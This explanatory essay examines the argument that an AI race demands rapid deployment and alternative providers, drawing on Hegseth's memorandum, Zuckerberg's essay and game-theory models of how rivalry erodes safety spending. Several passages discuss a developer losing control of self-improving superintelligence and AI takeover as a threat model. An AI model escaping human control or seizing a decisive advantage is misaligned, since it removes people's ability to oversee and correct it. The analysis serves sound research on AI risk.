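# The AI race as an argument for rapid deployment and alternative providers

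## What the AI race is and how it enters the argument

The term "AI race" commonly refers to the competition among companies, countries and armed forces to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. People usually invoke it to support a demand. Their simplest argument is that the race is important and the current supply of AI is too slow, too restricted or too concentrated in a few hands. They conclude that AI must reach its users faster and that some of it must come from suppliers other than the ones those users now depend on.

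Governments and companies both argue this way. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made this argument in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He sent it to senior leaders of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered the Pentagon to have the newest AI models running within 30 days of their public release. Other orders concern who supplies the models. Program managers are to design systems so that they can replace components at commercial speed, and the Pentagon is to use models without usage rules that might limit lawful military work.

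Meta made the AI race argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on August 10, 2026. He warned that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He also objected to a small number of institutions holding the most powerful AI, and wanted several leading developers as well as freely downloadable models.

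### Three contests with one name

Companies race against each other for customers and, on more ambitious accounts, to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any person. Zuckerberg called AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He wrote that rivals copy an innovation within months, but that even a two-month lead is worth a great deal because customers always want the most advanced model. According to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI that exists in practice is between companies, most of them American.

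When politicians speak of the AI race, they generally mean competition between the United States and China. The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recall. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

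It is harder to say what the winning country would win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reports that promoters of the AI race idea mention research breakthroughs, control of technical standards and the arrival of AGI, and contrasts these with the clear goals of earlier races, such as putting a man on the moon.

Armed forces also compete to put AI to military use. This is the contest Hegseth describes in his memorandum. He names no opponents, only "adversaries", and the American lead he wants to extend is in integrating the technology. He told the Pentagon to measure how quickly it learns, updates its systems and adopts new ones, and to treat those rates as decisive. Training the best model is only a small part of this contest, since the Pentagon gets its leading models from American companies.

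A gain in one of these contests does not always mean a gain in another. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, that does not put the United States further ahead of China. A country could also have the best models and a military that barely uses them. Speakers still link the contests, sometimes with a reason. Hegseth wrote that the pace of commercial innovation fuels the military race. Zuckerberg moved from the release dates of American companies to the standing of the United States in one sentence.

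### Who is competing in December 2026

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

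The leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump announced at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia is on the list chiefly as a maker of the chips that AI developers need. The same six companies were still making commitments under the accord in early December, when *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on their deadlines.

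The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues included models from all five (Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, Hunyuan and GLM) among their examples of language systems, alongside others from France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland. The list was not a ranking, and the size of the gap between contenders depends a good deal on how it is measured.

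All five Chinese companies have published open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the developer cannot restrict what users then do with it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet.

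A provider is a company that supplies a customer with AI models, and a customer may have several. The Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together in July 2025, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported. In August 2026 it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An alternative provider is a supplier or developer that a customer or investor brings in alongside the current one or to replace it. It may be an established company, a new laboratory, or anyone willing to run an open-weight model.

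### Rivalry, framing and alignment

Race dynamics are the effects of rivalry on how companies or states behave, especially how fast they move and how much care they take. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, describes AI developers or "state-like actors" competing to develop and deploy AI quickly for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk of releasing unsafe or error-prone systems. In the extreme case, called a race to the bottom, each competitor keeps cutting precautions to gain on the others.

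Race framing means describing a situation as a race, whether or not the gains go mainly to whoever arrives first. One can study the framing as political speech without settling that question. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces an "arms race frame" in American debate since 2022, in which AI policy becomes a contest between nations and security takes priority over regulation. As an example of how the framing is used, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that rules on training with copyrighted material would damage American prospects in the race with China. Rendall and colleagues write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

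Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, but this definition leaves open whose intentions count. For Zuckerberg, an aligned system shares the goals of the person using it, within legal and safety limits. He contrasts this with labs that, in his view, impose a central set of values. Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, but he did not define the term. Bengio and colleagues allow for several readings, since an AI system's conduct can conflict with what its developer, its user or society at large wants. When someone uses the word in an argument for speed, readers therefore have to ask which of these failures that person would tolerate.

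### Developing a model, releasing it and putting it to use

"Faster AI" can mean at least three things. To develop a model, the developer first collects data, then pre-trains the model by running enormous amounts of text, images or sound through it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. Finally, the developer releases the model by publishing its weights or selling access to it.

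Deployment, or use, means building the model into a working system and giving it a task. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. They also distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a company uses the system for its own work.

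These steps don't have to happen together. A lab can finish a model and never release it, while its own staff use it every day. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs keep powerful models to themselves. He proposes that labs give the government intermediate versions of a model still in training, so that officials can repair weaknesses in critical computer systems before the public gets the finished model. A buyer can also speed up its own use of AI without any change in what developers do. The 30 days in Hegseth's order start when a model is released, and the order doesn't directly affect the release date.

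People making the race argument often move between these steps without defending the connection. A speaker may begin by claiming that the United States must be first to develop AGI and end by demanding that a government office install a chatbot this quarter. The demand follows only with a separate claim, for instance that revenue from today's customers pays for tomorrow's training, or that an organization learns to use advanced AI only by using the AI it can get now. Such a claim may well be true. The demand needs less additional support when the contest is about use, as in Hegseth's memorandum, because adopting AI sooner is then already part of being ahead.

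### Two conclusions from one race

The argument ends in two demands, speed and alternatives, and both start from the premise that there is a race whose winner gains something large that latecomers do not share. (Which payoffs make a competition a race in this sense is a question for game theory.) From there they need different support. Someone who argues for speed has to hold that

- deploying AI faster improves the chance of winning the contest in question, and
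- the harm that haste may cause is smaller than the harm of losing.

Someone who argues for alternative providers has to hold that

- dependence on the present providers is a weakness, because they might fail, refuse certain uses or become too powerful,
- another provider is good enough for the work, or can become so in time, and
- bringing it in costs less than the weakness it removes.

A buyer can act on either conclusion alone. The Pentagon reached agreements with four companies about six months before Hegseth's order on speed, and having four providers does not oblige a customer to install each new model within a month. A customer could also meet the 30-day rule with a single provider by installing every model that company releases as soon as it appears.

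In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues for both rapid deployment and having several labs, but for different reasons. He argues for speed because the American lead is narrow, and concedes that if American labs get more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks may lead to safer results. He argues for several labs because he thinks power should be balanced, so that others can check any single AI system or institution, and labs whose models have different values could do some of that checking. This second argument would hold even if the American lead grew or China had no AI industry.

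The demands for rapid deployment and for alternative providers coincide when a buyer regards its present provider as the obstacle. If that provider delivers late, switching to a faster rival meets both. The connection is less simple when the provider restricts use. Hegseth's memorandum directed that contracts for AI services should permit "any lawful use", which concerns what the military may do with a model rather than how soon it gets one. By September 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over such limits, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other providers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

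## When a competition is a race

The demand for speed and the demand for alternative providers both assume a race, but several parties hurrying in the same direction do not make one. For a true race,

- there has to be a finishing line, a point where one competitor has arrived and the others have not,
- most of the prize has to go to whoever crosses it first, and
- the winner has to be able to keep the prize long enough to use it.

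Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a competition as a race only if it has a finishing line. Countries compete over economic output, but "there is no GDP race", since no level of output ends the contest. The only finishing line they can identify for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". If AI never gives anyone that much power, the country that comes second loses something but can eventually catch up.

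### Electricity, cars and the atomic bomb

Scott Alexander tests the idea on electricity and cars in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If anyone won the race for electricity, it was perhaps Thomas Edison, who got rich. But his success didn't especially help the United States, and every developed country has electricity today. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still build them, but Toyota and Tesla came much later and matter just as much. Both technologies went through many improvements between the first prototypes and widespread use, so it is hard to say where the finish line was.

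Edison and Ford each profited privately. An AI company may similarly be in something close to a race for customers while its country is not in a race.

The atomic bomb comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Alexander calls it a binary technology because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within four weeks. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. Sam Roggeveen argues in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that whether four years is long enough depends on what the winner needs to do in that time. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. In the Cold War, coming second, third or even fourth mattered less.

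The development of the atomic bomb also shows that a true race need not be close. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), all five major powers in the war tried to build the bomb, but only the United States committed the resources it required. Even the American program started slowly. When Britain sent a report with better theory, the head of the program filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Once the government took the project seriously, it spent $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. Many of the physicists who joined the American effort did so because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

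On the evidence so far, advanced AI looks more like electricity than like the atomic bomb. Alexander writes that a country two years behind another has slightly worse AI, which is very different from having none. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader in AI struggles to keep its discoveries to itself. A leader that speeds up can therefore speed up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept the method quiet. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

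*Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that far greater private investment has not given the United States a lasting lead over China in AI capability. It puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted decades, notably in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. An American lead in AI might therefore last longer if it depended mainly on chips and data centers rather than on ideas.

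### Three games with the same two players

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check whether a developer gains by going fast. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to go slowly or fast, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

The game that people usually have in mind when they talk about an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma:

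| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by going fast. A self-interested A will therefore go fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slowly. Promising to slow down doesn't help unless something enforces the promise, because each side gains by breaking it.

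The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a rabbit alone:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on B. If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by going slowly and 3 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. It is stable for both to go slowly or for both to go fast, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, A should go slowly if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A treaty to go slowly is much easier to keep in this game, because a player who is sure the other will comply has no reason to cheat.

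In the last game, speed by either player ruins both:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes fast** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A can never gain by going fast here. If B has held back, A loses everything by going fast, and if B has gone fast, A gets 0 whatever it does. A self-interested player therefore goes slowly, even if it doesn't care about or trust the other player at all.

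Two developers might race in any of these games, so the speed of AI companies is poor evidence about which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, each races because it expects the other to. In the game of shared ruin, they may have misjudged the danger, or the people deciding may stand to gain personally from racing. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, made this last point in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay for Time. She wrote that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal.

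### Grace's case that AI is not clearly an arms race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares three versions of an arms race. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, a player gives up 1 unit to build weapons, and a player who alone has weapons takes 10 units from the other. In the second, which she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build. The third falls between these and is a stag hunt. Building brings a 50% chance of ruin for both players, and if ruin doesn't come, a lone builder takes the 10 units as before. Building alone is now worth −1 on average and holding back together is worth 0, so each player wants to hold back if the other will. But if the other builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10, so each player wants to build too.

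Under Grace's payoffs, the game is an arms race when the chance of ruin is below 45%, because building is then the better choice even if the rival does not build. From 45% to 90%, it is a stag hunt. Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the rival builds. Grace says she made up the payoffs, and they understate the harm of human extinction by treating it as only ten times as bad as spending a research budget. She concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race, and that people who treat it as one have skipped a step in their argument.

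If the danger from AI is great enough, slowing down may not take much diplomacy. Grace observes that the whole world avoids eating sand without any agreement, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Good information about the danger of AI could similarly achieve some of what people expect from treaties.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), Grace grants that AI developers are going fast and call what they are doing a race, but argues that this does not make it one. Chess champions who play chess furiously at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are not in a chess tournament, even if they believe they are. In her version of the Greek legend, several cities each try to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, though no one knows whether the horses hold treasure or hostile soldiers. The other cities' efforts give a city little reason to want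 the biggest horse in its own square. Grace argues that the distinction matters because people use the race to excuse large risks to everyone else and to give up on persuading rivals to stop.

Someone who thinks the risk is small can accept all of this and still conclude that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, examines how small the risk has to be. Suppose that disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, and that whoever builds superintelligence first has a probability q of losing control of it. Building while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if q is less than 1/(1 + k). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman,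 also concludes that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because a developer cannot lose to a rival that has paused. This partly answers one common defense of racing, but the worse it is to lose, the more each side needs to trust the other. In the stag hunt above, A should go slowly if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If the payoff for going slowly alone falls from 1 to −7, A has to be more than 90% sure. A second Lowy Institute essay, on why deterrence cannot stop an arms race over AGI, predicts that states will race even toward a likely catastrophe, because they see certain defeat as worse. Defeat is certain only if the rival races, but a government that cannot see inside its rival's data centers may well assume that the rival is racing.

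A further disagreement is about whether a second racer adds to the danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and expected damage of r to both players. If two efforts do twice the damage of one, then

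- at r = 1/4, both players start and both are better off, as in healthy competition,
- at r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and
- at r = 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, whatever the other does.

But self-improving AI may either always end in disaster or never do so. In that case, a second effort adds no risk, and r = 3/2 produces a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this situation to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house burns easily, both lose their homes, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. He suspects that people get into this situation by habit. In his example, the tenants have always lit small candles without harm, but today the shop has only huge ones.

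A and B are also equals, which real competitors seldom are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can start ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and fear losing control of AI less than they fear the rival's victory, both race. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the other state keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. A symmetric table cannot show that outcome, which gives a cautious leader reason to worry.

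### If a short lead could decide everything

Alexander makes one large exception to his claim that AI is like electricity. If an AI system could rapidly and repeatedly improve its own intelligence, there would be a threshold, and whoever crossed it first would win. A country six months behind its rival might find that the rival had gained fusion power and starships overnight.

Alexander does not think the prospect of an AI that rewrites itself many times in one night helps the people who want to race. Its makers would have no chance to find and repair faults between versions, so the winner would almost certainly lose control of it. He therefore accuses many advocates of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises alignment but as a race for survival when someone proposes a delay. He adds that even if the AI stayed under control, there would be so much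 wealth afterwards that it would hardly matter who had won, provided that the winner was not a sadist. This is the weakest part of his case, because the usual fear about an authoritarian victory is a permanent loss of freedom, which wealth would not restore.

The strongest reply to Alexander is that self-improvement need not happen overnight to be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to speed up its own development (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A few months could separate AI at about human level from AI far beyond it. That might give the leader enough time to test each version but the rival too little to catch up. The leader could then automate its main industries and produce far more than anyone else, making its temporary advantage a lasting one.

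For this to happen, AI progress has to speed up in a particular way. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every three months and the rival is six months behind. The rival always has a quarter of the leader's capability, so it neither catches up nor falls further behind in proportion. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the same six months become an ever larger gap. If progress slows, the gap closes. Arbel and Tokson expect it to slow, because returns on research usually diminish and because AI needs chips, factories and electricity. In 2024 alone, they write, China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid has. (The figure is hard to credit for a single year's additions, but China's lead in building power stations is not in dispute.)

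Alexander also doubted rapid self-improvement, but he was writing when GPT-4 was new. In November 2026, Conitzer reported that AI companies were starting to pursue it and that current systems made it plausible. He also got an AI to train a small language model from scratch with a single prompt that gave almost no instructions. The model was poor, and the experiment does not show that an AI can design an AI better than itself. But the possibility is harder to dismiss now than when Alexander wrote.

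The winner would still have to turn better AI into power over a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that a superintelligent system could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson point out that to keep its lead, the winner would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and few politicians who talk of winning the race say they want any of these.

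If its assumptions hold, Aschenbrenner's reply describes a true race, in which the reward goes to whoever first develops AI that rapidly improves itself while remaining under control.

### Five contests between the United States and China

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND think the picture of a single race is entirely wrong. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their Foreign Affairs essay *The Real AI Race*, they count five contests between the two countries. The countries are competing to develop the most advanced AI, use it in national security, spread it through the economy, and supply the rest of the world with AI technology. The fifth contest is a race to the bottom on safety. Kahl and Mitre think the United States leads narrowly in the first and is in a far more precarious position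 in the others.

*The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) argues that the United States and China could each lead in different parts of AI, with no overall winner. American companies make the most capable models and control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, against about 10% for Chinese companies. China may do better at building slightly less advanced, cheaper AI into machines, factories and infrastructure, and at selling it abroad.

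Developing frontier models is different from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces. According to Kahl and Mitre, China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has factories that run around the clock without human workers. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) adds the examples of ports, power grids and hospitals, and suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment at scale. The article argues that public trust and safety will determine who succeeds, not that the United States should simply hurry.

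China's armed forces also work on diffusion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a system that moves commercial techniques into military use through state direction and procurement. It cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military contract awards related to AI from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense institutes dominated, but many newer suppliers also won contracts. The Pentagon, by contrast, has habitually adopted too little of what American companies invent. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is meant to fix this with seven leading projects, and it requires each military department, command and agency to name at least three more that will follow their example.

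Being first matters much more in some of these contests than in others. At the frontier, a lead of a few months matters enormously if AI systems start rapidly improving themselves, but otherwise not very much. Kahl and Mitre themselves say that the first-mover advantage there "may not prove decisive" as advanced models become easier to get.

Military adoption of AI may have a deadline that nobody knows in advance, even though it has no finish line. If a war starts, the side that uses AI better at that moment has an advantage, and the other side can't postpone the war to catch up. This is a good argument for quickly fielding systems that work, but an army gains little by being the first to install a new model it can't rely on.

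Economic adoption is the closest match to electricity. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI well is no worse off because a hospital in Wuhan started earlier. A country that adopts AI late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime, and perhaps some export markets, but still gets most of the gain.

The competition to supply the world's AI technology is closer to a race, because countries that build their data centers around one supplier's chips and standards may find it expensive to switch. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, proposed a finish line, saying that the United States is winning if 80% of the world uses American technology. But the first supplier to reach that share need not have the best model. Kahl and Mitre warn that China is offering "good enough" systems and subsidized infrastructure to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that American companies have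 neglected. Customers can also switch models more easily than they can replace data centers, and Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that would keep customers with the first supplier.

Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid the race to the bottom, since both would suffer from the resulting accidents.

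## How rivalry lowers spending on safety

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to make its model more capable. A developer can do that work at its own pace unless it has rivals, in which case it has to consider what it loses to them in the meantime.

Suppose a developer has a new model ready, and one more month of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $190 billion, so the testing is worth $4 billion to the world but only $0.2 billion to the developer. If the delay costs the developer $1 billion because customers switch to a rival, it will skip the testing, even if it isn't reckless and judges the danger correctly. The rival would gain that $1 billion, so the industry as a whole would not lose it.

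In this example, the developer skips the test only because it both has a rival and escapes most of the harm. Without the rival, a month's delay might cost it just $0.1 billion in postponed income, and it would run the test. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would run the test despite the rival. The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for everyone else.

Once one developer skips its test, the others would lose more customers than before by spending a month on testing, so they have more reason to skip it too.

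### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this reasoning, and later work on AI races still builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

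A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers cutting it by a tiny amount, ε.

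- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which here is just ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or s, so it gains εs.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/2.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = 1/2. (For n teams, the general formula is s = µ/en, or complete safety if µ is at least en.) Both teams therefore take half the possible precautions, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

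When both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the other has no reason to challenge it. This happens when s equals its lead in capability divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead will choose a safety level of only 0.2, because its rival could then draw level only by abandoning safety entirely. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the leader's safety also averages a third, and the probability of disaster rises to 67%.

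This was the surprising result of the model. Teams that know where they stand take more risk on average, because a close race becomes extremely dangerous once both sides know it is close. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, µ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
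| **Enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column, and so does raising µ, which makes skill matter more and corner-cutting less. But the table doesn't support secrecy in general. When enmity is 0.5, the teams are safer if they know everything than if each knows only about itself, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Complete ignorance is also hard to arrange. Companies that publish test scores with every new model are much closer to the right-hand column than the left.

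The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that teams work out their best choices in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the last assumption with an evolutionary model, in which a population of players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe players develop AI s times as fast as safe ones (s is a speed here), but run a risk p of losing everything.

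If the prize is near and large, players as a group do better by being safe when p, the risk that an unsafe player loses the prize, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33%, because an unsafe group reaches the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keeps it only two thirds of the time. But when players imitate one another, safe behavior spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

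Between 33% and 78%, players copy one another and all end up worse off, and regulation would help. Below 33%, forcing everyone to be safe would leave the players worse off. Han and colleagues also find that safe players do better when the prize is far away, because income along the way then matters more than finishing first. In some of those cases, players are more cautious than is good for them. These comparisons include only the players' welfare, so harm to bystanders would strengthen the case for regulation.

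### Three labs on the way to superhuman AI

Gan (2026) quantifies the same mechanism for AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three labs that go through a "takeoff period" at the same time. This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months. Better models also make research more productive, so progress accelerates. A lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and finishes at 18 months.

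Danger comes from two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use creates some danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates more. Safety research reduces both by building up knowledge, S. In Gan's notation, the hazard at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger from models in use and k is the danger from each step forward. Both depend on how capable the models are. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36.

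Slowing down therefore lets labs reach each new level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger at each level for more months. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger over the relevant range.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If none happens, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. A lab with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

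Gan then asks how much safer an extra month of delay has to make the world before a lab accepts it. The measure is the total hazard over the whole period, where 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe if the total is small. Suppose a common rule sets one research share for all the labs, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. It accepts another month if this lowers the total by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving the money a month later. A racing lab demands 0.083, which is 33 times as much. That consists of

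- 0.0025 for the later income,
- 0.005 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and
- 0.075 for the worse odds of winning the prize.

The results, including what happens when Gan removes one of the two causes of racing, are as follows:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
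| **They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **They choose separately, but speed wins no prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| **A common rule that may add at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

With a common rule, the probability falls further, to 4.1%, if every lab also raises its safety share from 5% to 25%.

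A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. It is about one eight-hundredth of the share the labs use when racing, and they would finish within six years only because their total computing power keeps doubling. It is hard to imagine a government or an industry agreeing to that. The case in the last row is easier to imagine, but it leaves almost an even chance of catastrophe. Gan's comparison of 18 months with 69 is better evidence for strong incentives than for the claim that any achievable rule would make AI safe.

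### Why the contest's share depends on the order

The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap due to the contest for the prize depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap, so the externality appears to matter little. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

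The shares differ because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives every private advantage of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Neither cause alone produces a research share near 50%. The 91% does not mean that making companies answer for the harm they do would achieve little.

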